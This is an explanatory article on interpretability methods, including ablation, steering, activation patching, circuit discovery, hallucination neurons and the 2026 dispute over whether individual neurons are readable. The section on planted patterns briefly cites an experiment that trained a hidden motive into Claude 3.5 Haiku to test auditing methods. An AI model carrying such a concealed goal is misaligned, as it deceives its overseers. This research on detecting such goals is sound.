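Large networks have many directions that a probe can read but that don't affect the rest of the network. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP block turns the activations of 3,072 neurons into 768 numbers for the residual stream, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions (three quarters) have no effect outside the block.

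Researchers test whether a network uses a pattern by changing the activation and measuring the effect on the output. They can remove the activation (ablation), increase it (steering) or replace it with the activation from another input (activation patching). The table shows the results of all three on the small network.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual activation | $x$ | 0 | $x$ |
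| Output if the unit is set to zero | $x$ | $x$ | 0 |
| Output if the unit is raised by 1 | $x$ | $x+2$ | $x+1$ |
| Output with the unit's activation from input $x'$ | $x$ | $x$ | $x'$ |

Ablation and patching both identify unit 3, which carries the signal, but steering has its largest effect on unit 2, which is inactive on every input.

### Ablation

The simplest form of ablation sets a unit to zero. Researchers can also set it to its average, or to its activation on a randomly chosen input, which is called resample ablation. Barez and colleagues recommend measuring both how much of a behaviour disappears without a set of units and how much remains when only those units work normally. If $M$ is the model's score on the task, $M_{\text{without}}$ its score with the units ablated and $M_{\text{only}}$ its score with everything else ablated, then

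$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{without}}}{M}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M_{\text{only}}}{M}.$$

If either of two units can do the same job alone, each has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1. A researcher who tested only necessity would conclude that neither unit matters.

Both tests need a control, because removing almost any 50 neurons does some damage. The usual control is to ablate random sets of the same size, preferably from the same layers and with similar activations. Barez and colleagues also recommend measuring the effect on other tasks. For example, ablating a supposed neuron for French verbs might make the model worse at them only because it hurts the model's French in general.

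Ablation can mislead by putting the network into a state that never occurs naturally. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) examined this problem in neurons that help four language models classify statements as true or false. It paired each true statement with a false one that differed in a single detail. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. Setting the activation to zero moves it further from 5 than the false statement does, so the neuron signals "false" more strongly than it would for a false statement.

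Ahmad and colleagues measure this with a dose,

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta},$$

where $v$ is the value the researcher sets, $m$ is the midpoint of the neuron's two activations, and $\Delta$ is its activation on the partner statement minus its activation on the current one. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. In the example, $m$ is 4, so zeroing the neuron is a dose of −4 for the true statement and +4 for the false one. Instead of removing the signal, it reverses and exaggerates it in one case and exaggerates it in the other. Averages are safer but not exact, because each pair of statements has its own midpoint.

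### When other parts compensate

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant because later parts of the network compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport an athlete plays. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the correct answer than before. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together offset about 70 per cent of the loss. Ablating a layer that directly adds 10 points to the answer's score might therefore lower the score by only 3.

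*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same kind of compensation after ablating single attention heads, but found it imperfect and noisy. It isn't obvious why a network would have backups for a failure that never happens in normal use. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, could have explained the backups, but McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without it.

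Ahmad and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, which is that nothing switches on. Some later units always work against the signal, and when the signal shrinks, so does their opposition. The researchers describe a unit's contribution to the correct verdict as

$$E(\lambda) = c + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose given to the earlier neuron and $\gamma$ is fixed. If $c$ is 0 and $\gamma$ is −2, the unit lowers the score by 2 in the intact model and by 0 once the signal is gone. Someone who looked only at the change would see a gain of 2 and might call it repair.

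In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the total effect on the verdict. Of 81 later units and directions that these neurons could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at other doses fairly well ($R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91). A backup that switches on only after a failure would be unlikely to follow a straight line. However, the researchers picked units whose weights relate to words such as "true" and "false", and mainly studied one task, so it is unclear how much of the compensation in other work has this cause.

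A small effect from ablating a unit is weak evidence that the unit is unimportant, because later parts of the network may compensate for its loss. Researchers can check for this by measuring the unit's direct effect, with everything after it held at its original value, and comparing that with the total effect.

### Steering

Researchers can steer a model by adding a multiple of a direction to its activations, $h + \alpha v$, and check whether the output changes as the direction's description predicts. The main control is to add a random vector of the same length, because any large enough change to the activations will change the output. If steering towards "cats" produces text about cats but the random vector only makes the text worse, the direction has a specific effect.

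Successful steering still doesn't show that the network uses the direction. It is better evidence that the direction can affect the network's behavior than that it normally does. Unit 2 in the small network, for example, would pass this test easily, although it is always zero in normal use.

Steering strength also matters. The straight lines that Ahmad and colleagues fitted held only within the normal range of activations, and the response levelled off when they went beyond a full reversal of the signal. A researcher who steers at ten times the normal strength may therefore learn little about the effect at normal strength. It helps to measure a direction's usual range first and report results for several strengths within it.

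### Activation patching

Activation patching avoids some of these problems by using activations that the network itself produced. To find where a model stores the location of the Eiffel Tower, a researcher runs it on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activation of one component. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the saved one. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the component carries information that determines the answer.

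Researchers can also patch a single direction $v$ of length 1 and leave the rest of the activation alone:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + \big(v\cdot h' - v\cdot h\big)\,v,$$

where $h'$ is the saved activation. They often find $v$ with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains the direction so that patching it changes the output in the desired way.

Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a direction can activate a route that the network doesn't normally use. In their small network, patching the direction halfway between units 1 and 2 from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch seems to work perfectly, but it doesn't change unit 3. Instead, it changes unit 2, which can affect the output but normally has the same value for every input. It does this by adding half of the difference between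 the two inputs in unit 1, which can't affect the output itself.

They looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model reads a sentence in which two people go to a shop and one of them gives something to someone, and it has to name the other person. Earlier work had found that attention heads pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the MLP block in layer 8 contributes very little. DAS nevertheless found a direction in that block that seemed to carry the names' order. The table shows what percentage of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. At 100 per cent, the model preferred neither name on average.

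| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in that residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that has no effect on the output eliminated most of the patch's effect. If the direction had worked in the normal way, removing that part should have made little difference.

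Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who had developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They see such cases as ordinary facts about how networks spread information over many units. They also regard a direction that flips at most 4.2 per cent of answers as a failed search, not a misleading success. Makelov and colleagues had argued that counting flipped answers is too strict a measure, because several components often share a job, and three components that each remove half of the preference would together change the answer.

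Wu and colleagues also tried the test from the third row of the table on the small network. Even unit 3 failed, keeping only 20 per cent of its effect. But this figure depends on leaving the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, the patch has its full effect. The same is true for the misleading direction, because only one direction in that network affects the output, so the test can't distinguish unit 3 from the misleading direction there.

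The best evidence on GPT-2 Small is that copying everything in the MLP block did not push the model towards the other name, so the model can't normally be getting the order of the names from this block. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the block might contain two signals that cancel each other out, but they think this is unlikely to be true of every block where the effect could appear.

### When a part does more than the whole

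The residual-stream direction in the table removed more of the preference than the whole residual stream did, even though the direction is only part of it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain results like this. If we split an activation into parts at right angles to one another and patch each part separately, the sum of their effects equals, to a first approximation, the effect of patching the entire activation. So if the whole has an effect of 1 and one direction has an effect of 3, the rest must have an effect of about −2, which is left out when we patch only the direction.

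DAS training favours such directions because its usual objective keeps rewarding a patch for making the new answer more likely, even beyond the level that the new input itself would produce. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, judging film reviews, the learned direction changed the score for "terrible" against "great" three times as much as replacing the whole review did. Tanyel and Ayvaz found in fourteen models that most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of the whole input instead.

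A random direction is too weak a control for a trained one, because training selects a direction for its large effect from a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing the trained direction with a patch of the whole activation at the same place, which involves no training. An effect larger than that of the whole patch should not count as stronger evidence, so the extra 17 points for the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 Small don't strengthen the evidence that the model uses it, though Makelov and colleagues had other evidence that it does.

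Passing this control isn't proof either. In the small network, patching the misleading direction and patching all three units have exactly the same effect.

### Automating the search for circuits

GPT-2 Small has tens of thousands of connections between its components, too many to patch by hand. ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, automates the patching. It works backwards from the output, one connection at a time, replacing what one component passes to another with the value from a contrasting input. If the output barely changes, ACDC permanently removes the connection. The remaining connections form a circuit, a proposed explanation of how the network does the task.

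ACDC's result depends on the threshold for "barely" and on the order in which it tests connections. If two connections carry the same information, ACDC may remove the first because the second is still there, and then have to keep the second. The resulting circuit will work but won't show the redundancy. McGrath and colleagues discovered the Hydra effect while working on a similar algorithm, and warn that ranking components by the damage from ablation doesn't fully reflect how the intact network works.

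Later methods save time by estimating the effect of each patch from gradients,

$$\text{effect} \approx (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a},$$

where $a$ is the original activation, $a'$ the replacement and $M$ the output score. A few runs are enough to estimate every connection at once, but the estimate can be far off if the output doesn't change in proportion to the activation. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a sample of estimates with real patches. Researchers have also started building circuits from single neurons or learned features instead of whole attention heads and MLP blocks. Since 2025 a benchmark called MIB has compared methods by how well their circuits reproduce a model's behaviour.

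### Hallucination neurons

In 2025 Gao and colleagues reported that a tiny share of a language model's neurons could detect and influence hallucinations, which are false statements the model makes up. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the work on Gemma 3 4B and on MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. They had each model answer every question ten times and kept only the questions it always got right or always got wrong. They then trained a probe on all 348,160 neurons with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and called the neurons with nonzero weights hallucination neurons.

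The probe needed very few neurons to tell hallucinated answers from correct ones. For Gemma, it kept nine neurons for general trivia and eight for biomedical questions. If we pick one hallucinated and one correct answer at random, the probe gives the hallucinated one the higher score 81 per cent of the time for trivia and 97 per cent for biomedicine. It did worse on a third set of questions, taken from web searches, where it used four neurons and scored the hallucinated answer higher 63 per cent of the time.

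However, the probe could have picked other neurons. Cavus and colleagues checked this using a second trivia run, which selected ten neurons instead of nine and brought Gemma's total across the three sets of questions to 22. Of these, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe didn't select. The type of penalty used to train the probe tends to keep one member of a correlated group more or less arbitrarily. When Cavus and colleagues resampled the training data, the selections changed considerably. With a different penalty, which spreads weight over correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the original neurons ranked as high as before. The probes for biomedical and web questions had no neurons in common, yet each predicted hallucinations on the other's questions better than chance.

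The ablation results are weaker than Cavus and colleagues suggest. The table gives the share of correct answers after each intervention.

| | Gemma, trivia | MedGemma, biomedicine |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 49.6% | 48.6% |
| Hallucination neurons set to zero | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| Hallucination neurons doubled | 49.0% | 46.7% |
| Random neurons from the same layers | 48.2% | 50.4% |

Cavus and colleagues conclude that the hallucination neurons have a significant effect beyond that of random ones. But their significance test compared the model with those neurons zeroed to the unmodified model, not to the random control. In Gemma, zeroing the hallucination neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, and zeroing random neurons lowered it by 1.4. In MedGemma, zeroing random neurons changed accuracy more than zeroing the hallucination neurons did, though in the opposite direction. Switching off neurons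 that produce hallucinations should also make answers more accurate, but here it made them less accurate. The neurons are useful for detecting hallucinations, but the experiment provides little evidence that they cause hallucinations, let alone that hallucinations arise only there.

### Two explanations of the same network

The right mechanism can be hard to identify even in a tiny network that researchers can examine completely. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) and *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied networks with one hidden layer that learned to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging items. Five items have 120 permutations, and doing one after another always gives one of the same 120. The network receives two permutations and has to output the result, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

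Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the network multiplies matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each permutation $a$ in such a way that $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. In this account, the network looks up the two matrices, multiplies them and gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\mathrm{tr}\,\rho(abc^{-1}),$$

where tr is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when $c$ is the correct answer, because $abc^{-1}$ then leaves every item in place. Modular addition with angles on a circle is a special case, with rotations as the matrices. Two sets of matrices explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. The team also ablated parts of the network that the account predicts should matter, which hurt performance, and parts that it treats as noise, which did not.

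Stander and colleagues trained the same kind of network but found something different. They noticed in a histogram of one neuron's inputs that the values fell into a few separate groups. Each group corresponded to a coset, such as a set of permutations that all move an item from one given position to another.

For example, suppose we want to know whether two permutations, applied in sequence, move an item from position 5 to position 1. The first moves the item from position 5 to some position $j$, and the second moves whatever is in position $k$ to position 1. The item ends up in position 1 exactly when $j = k$. A neuron can test for this if the first permutation contributes $2j - 6$ to its input and the second contributes $6 - 2k$, because the sum, $2(j - k)$, is zero only when $j = k$. The neuron can't distinguish negative sums from zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs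 reversed. Repeating this test for all 25 combinations of starting and final positions identifies the resulting permutation.

Stander and colleagues also tested their account with interventions, so both accounts had causal evidence even though they describe different algorithms. An ablation can show that a network needs certain weights, but that result may be consistent with more than one theory of what the weights compute.

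Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that the matrices in the network permute a small set of vectors. For permutations of five items, the main set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and the matrices shuffle them in the same way as the permutations shuffle the items. This explains both why Chughtai and colleagues saw matrices and why Stander and colleagues saw neurons whose inputs depend only on where a particular item goes.

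### Proofs as a test of an explanation

Wu and colleagues compared the explanations by using each to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. Their program, called a verifier, takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns this minimum. The minimum has to be valid even if the explanation is wrong, so a bad explanation leads to a low minimum rather than a false one.

The verifier builds an idealised network that works exactly as the explanation describes. It calculates how far the correct answer is ahead of the best wrong answer in this network, and then finds an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. Suppose the correct answer is ahead by 4 points and no score differs by more than 1.5. In the worst case, the correct answer loses 1.5 points and the best wrong answer gains 1.5, but the correct answer still wins by 1.

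A program could also find the exact accuracy by trying all 14,400 inputs, without any explanation, so an explanation is useful only if it saves work. In Wu and colleagues' explanation, the scores depend only on how a proposed answer differs from the correct one. The correct answer therefore has the same lead in the idealised network for every pair of permutations, and the verifier needs to calculate that lead only once.

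Their verifier ran three times as fast as trying every input and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks they trained. With only the earlier explanations, they could not prove any useful minimum accuracy. A high guarantee is stronger evidence than an ablation, because it covers every input and accounts for every difference between the explanation and the real weights. A low guarantee is harder to interpret, because the explanation may be incomplete, or it may be right and the limits on the error too loose. The failure to prove a useful minimum from the earlier explanations therefore suggests that they are incomplete, but doesn't show that they are false.

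Such proofs will be difficult to use for large models. A threefold saving is small, a language model has far too many possible inputs, and there is no formula for the correct answer to most of them.

### Planted patterns

Researchers can also test a method on a network where they know the answer because they built it in. They can set the weights by hand, as Makelov and colleagues did, or train a model to have a particular habit, as in the experiment with the hidden motive in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They can then count both misses and false alarms, which nobody can do reliably for an ordinary language model.

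A method's failures on planted patterns are usually more informative than its successes. If patching a direction can give the wrong answer in a network with three hidden units, researchers have good reason to check for the same problem in GPT-2. Success is weaker evidence that the method will work on a trained model, because planted patterns are often cleaner than natural ones. A planted pattern may be in one place with no backup, while the patterns in a trained model overlap and other parts compensate when one is missing. Even a little more realism can make a large difference. In Korznikov and colleagues' test of sparse autoencoders, even the best one missed most of the planted directions once some were much more common than others.

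Training a habit into a real language model is more realistic, but researchers then know only what the model learned, not which units carry it. So they can test whether a method detects the habit, but not whether it identifies the right units.

Even with weights set by hand, the right place may not be unique. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the hidden layer of their small network can make the misleading direction take over the role of unit 3 without changing what the network computes. They regard the distinction between a normal and a dormant route as artificial in that example. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP block with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model, so the distinction is better justified there.

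## Are single neurons readable after all?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in modern networks are readable and that researchers gave up on them too early. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, had earlier contributed to the view that neurons are hard to interpret. While at OpenAI, he started the 2023 project in which GPT-4 described every neuron in GPT-2 XL. By the project's most generous measure, only about 1.7 per cent of those neurons were interpretable.

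The dispute that followed involves three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a short description can capture what a neuron does. The second is that neurons are the right unit to study, so researchers don't need sparse autoencoders (SAEs) or other learned directions. The third, and most ambitious, is that reading neurons explains a model's behaviour. Most of the new evidence is about the first claim.

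### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known example of a neuron with unrelated triggers is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects sharp shapes that open outwards like a V, which cat faces and car fronts both contain. Fox faces and some rising flames or jets of water also activate the neuron strongly, while soft, round shapes usually suppress it, according to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay.

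Researchers missed the V partly because they relied on feature visualizations, which are images a program generates to raise a neuron's activation. According to the Chinese technology site Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, the training photographs included so many cats and dogs that the program could raise the activation by adding whiskers or fur, and people who saw these details thought the neuron detected animals. Cammarata's team made the program follow the activations that real photographs produce, and also looked at what lowers the neuron's activation.

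Cammarata has also changed his mind about the circuit that he and Chris Olah first used to illustrate superposition. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, apparently so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. According to Leiphone, the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and faces the camera, which helps in recognising both dogs and cars. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit with the structure that superposition would predict.

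The V explanation is plausible, and the foxes and water jets support it because "cats and cars" would not have predicted them. But people can find something in common between almost any two things if they look long enough. A harder test would be to predict the neuron's activation on cats photographed from angles that hide the V, and on V shapes that aren't part of any familiar object.

Better tools explain only part of the change in vision networks. Cammarata trained ConvNeXt, a more modern design than InceptionV1, on the same data and at a similar size, and found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. When he retrained InceptionV1's original design, the neurons in its deep layers were still harder to read than ConvNeXt's, which he attributes to faults in the architecture rather than superposition.

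The ConvNeXt result is hard to reconcile with the 2023 experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, in which people found the units of newer vision networks no easier to understand than those of InceptionV1. Cammarata used different tools and a different standard of readability, so a blind test with outside participants would help resolve the disagreement.

### How a neuron could acquire several meanings

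Cammarata explains most of the remaining polysemantic neurons by what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron begins to respond to things related to what it already detects, and then to things related to those. In a language model, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last of these triggers would think they were unrelated.

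If neurons grow by generalizing, a neuron's meanings should be related, and a researcher should be able to find the links by following the neuron through training. Under superposition, a network would combine features just because they rarely occur together, so we could infer almost nothing about a neuron's other meanings from knowing one of them.

To test what happens when a layer has too few neurons, Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The 10 neurons were still readable but covered broader categories. Leiphone reports that a single neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

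This is evidence against arbitrary packing, but the test may have been too easy. Superposition is supposed to happen when features are sparse, and curves are common in photographs. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, features that were usually active did not share dimensions. A better test would narrow a layer that represents many rare things, such as particular breeds of dog or makes of car.

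Recursive generalization also needs a clear limit. A chain of associations can link almost any two words in a few steps, so a chain worked out afterwards is weak evidence. *DUNE*, a 2026 paper on splitting neurons into parts, reports some difficult cases from the very small model Gemma 3 270M, including one neuron that responds to both web styling and conversational prose, and another that responds to chemical, biological and software-related passages. Cammarata's account would be more convincing if records from training showed how such neurons had grown.

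### Ninety per cent of poles

For language models, Cammarata counts poles instead of neurons. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so each neuron has a positive pole and a negative one. This suits gated neurons, whose activations can be strongly positive or strongly negative in quite different situations. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata and colleagues estimated that

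- about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots
- about 7 per cent have two related jobs
- about 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

They found similar results in much larger models, including Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters.

The share of fully clean neurons is probably lower than the share of clean poles. If 90 per cent of poles had one main function, and a neuron's two poles were independent, both poles would be clean in only 81 per cent of neurons. A neuron with two clean poles could also still respond to two unrelated things, one with positive activations and the other with negative ones.

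Cammarata cautions that the estimate depends on how weak an activation must be before it is ignored, on the depth of the layer, and on what counts as "one thing", such as whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one or two. Weak activations mostly add related topics. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. When he counted only strong activations, about 97 per cent of the poles in the sets he examined closely were not arbitrary mixtures, but these samples were small. He advises against treating any single score as precise.

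He also notes that the audit tools can make a neuron look less readable than it is. One tool reported unrelated functions for the *Titanic* neuron because it used only the text before each token. In many of these cases, the neuron was predicting "boat" as the next word. The opposite mistake is just as possible, since a generous reader can invent a common theme for unrelated examples.

A test on 200 random neurons provides some protection against this. DeepTech reports that agents used each description to write new texts that should activate the neuron and texts with a similar meaning that should not. Among the descriptions that could be properly evaluated, 76 per cent of the texts meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, as did 11 per cent of the similar texts. With equal numbers of both, the descriptions would be right 82.5 per cent of the time. That is a good result, because similar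 texts are much harder to rule out than random ones. However, a description such as "V shapes or the word 'Tuesday'" could also pass the test, so accurate predictions don't establish that a neuron's meanings are related.

### A larger test of neuron descriptions

The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

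The team first tested whether weak activations matter. They kept the strongest 7.8 per cent of activations in the chosen experts, set the rest to zero and measured the model's loss, which is low when the model gives high probabilities to the correct next tokens. The loss rose by 2.9 per cent. If it started at 2, it would rise to 2.058, and the typical probability of the correct token would fall by about 5.6 per cent. This is a small average change, although predictions for a few tokens could still be much worse.

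Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Descriptions are also most accurate in these ranges. This helps to justify describing mainly strong activations, which people had long done without knowing how much they were leaving out.

They then interpreted each neuron by tracing which earlier neurons cause each activation and which later ones use it, rather than by checking whether the texts that activate it share a topic. They clustered these small circuits into groups called modes. Two texts on different topics can belong to the same mode if the network processes them in the same way. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that produced nearly all of the effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for "Tornado".

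Modes are a better basis than topics for deciding what a neuron does, because they reflect how the network uses it. But the number of modes depends on how finely the clustering divides the circuits, just as the number of topics depends on the reader. Few modes per neuron would therefore be evidence that neurons are special only if random directions had clearly more. The study includes random directions as baselines.

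Agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways. In the detection test, a language model used a description to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95 per cent of the time. In the simulation test, the model predicted the neuron's activation on each token, and the researchers replaced the real activations with the predictions. For strong activations, this reversed 73 per cent of the recoverable increase in loss from ablating the neuron. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that was recoverable, the predictions would recover about 0.0058. In the last test, agents used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

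The simulation score is the most informative of these results because it measures whether a description captures what the rest of the network uses from the neuron. The detection test is fairly easy because it uses random text. The record-breaking texts are impressive, but a description of only a neuron's strongest trigger could also produce them.

The study's conclusion is more moderate than the title of Cammarata's essay. Tigges and colleagues write that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic", but they claim that a neuron's important activations serve a few functions that a short description can cover.

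Simpler tools still give worse results. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares an ordinary small model with one designed so that few neurons are active at once. GPT-4o-mini described 100 random neurons from their top examples, then used the descriptions to predict which new examples activated each neuron, as half of them did. It was right 86.6 per cent of the time for the sparse model, a relative improvement of 43 per cent over the ordinary one. This implies a score of about 61 per cent for the ordinary model, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Goodfire's agents might do much better on the same neurons, or the neurons of such a small model might be less readable. Finding out would require testing the agents on them.

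A high score also doesn't guarantee that a neuron has a single meaning. In *DUNE*, one neuron's description scored 0.93 although the neuron responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose.

### Reading a neuron by what it adds

Goodfire has a commercial interest in the outcome, so results from other groups are especially useful. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

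*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Most earlier work described what activates a neuron, whereas Shone and Dunlap studied what a neuron contributes to the output. They interpreted each neuron's outgoing vector with the J-lens, a tool that relates a vector to tokens.

Their main example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It is active on a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", although the neuron looks polysemantic if judged by these inputs alone. Choi and colleagues' automatic description is based on what activates the neuron and doesn't mention the name. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by adding the reverse of its outgoing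 vector.

In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Each neuron has only one outgoing vector, so its output is bound to look more uniform than a list of inputs, but that vector could still have mixed unrelated concepts.

This way of reading identifies a neuron's effect but not its triggers, and a complete description would need both. If we know that a neuron adds "John", we still can't predict when it will do so. For that we would need to know which facts about people called John activate it, and those facts might have no simple pattern.

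### Unusual text

Everyone who describes neurons has to choose some text to test them on. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the two Goodfire studies but argues that their value depends on this choice. People want interpretability above all for situations that nobody anticipated, so a description that works on ordinary documents may fail where it matters most. The post suggests trying

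- prompts with a new pattern that the model has to learn on the spot
- random words
- strange tokens known to make models malfunction
- system prompts, which set a model's general instructions
- attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules.

The objection has precedent, since BERT's neurons seemed to mean different things on different data sets. The texts written by agents partly answer it because they are new and still activate the neurons as predicted. But the agents wrote those texts to fit the descriptions, so the texts would not show that a neuron for Colorado also responds to a malicious prompt in a way no description mentions.

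### Whether neurons are the right unit

Even if neurons can be described well, other units might be easier to describe or account for more of what the network does. One argument for using neurons is that the network itself computes with them, whereas an SAE is an approximation that has to be trained. Before Cammarata's essay, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had also shown that circuits built from neurons can be as sparse as those built from SAE features. That work came partly from Transluce, which had earlier described every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B.

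Shilov and colleagues describe one of these circuits, which handles subject–verb agreement, such as choosing between "is" and "are". It is about as accurate as a circuit built from SAE features. But agreement is simple and well understood, so the result doesn't establish that neurons will work as well for behaviours like planning or deception.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) supports both sides. A transcoder, a relative of the SAE, learns to reproduce what an MLP block does using features that are rarely active. Many of its features were close copies of single neurons, with nearly the same incoming and outgoing directions and similar activations. Training a transcoder provided little benefit for these features. The remaining features changed with the random starting weights and did not match the MLP's own local computation, but they included many interpretable concepts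 that no single neuron represented. A researcher who looked only at neurons would miss these concepts or have to assemble them from several neurons.

The most detailed criticism concerns how many neurons a model needs. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it measured how many neurons have to stay on per token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9 per cent, the increase in Goodfire's experiment. Six of the models were mixtures of experts, and the other 17 were dense, meaning that every token passes through all the neurons.

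In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token still rose steeply.

| Dense family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
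| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

At one description per second, reading about all 286,000 neurons would take 79 hours for a single token.

Goodfire's figure of 7.8 per cent also excludes the shared expert, which Qwen3.6-35B-A3B always runs alongside the experts that the router chooses. Tigges and colleagues didn't ablate the shared expert, and if it is counted, their method keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12 per cent were enough to stay within the same limit.

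The router may make neurons look more selective than they are. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons responded to few distinct tokens only when measured on the tokens the router had sent them. They looked almost as selective when k-means, rather than the router, grouped the same tokens. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends less on the token.

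These are good reasons not to generalize from one model's sparsity, but they do little to weaken Cammarata's 90 per cent estimate. The estimate concerns whether neurons have one main function, which can be true however many are active. It also comes from Qwen3-32B, a dense model without a router. inneratom-ai is planning a separate study of the 90 per cent claim. Preserving all of a model's predictions may take hundreds of thousands of neurons, but a single prediction can depend on far fewer. In the example from the first section, ablating six neurons changed Llama's top prediction.

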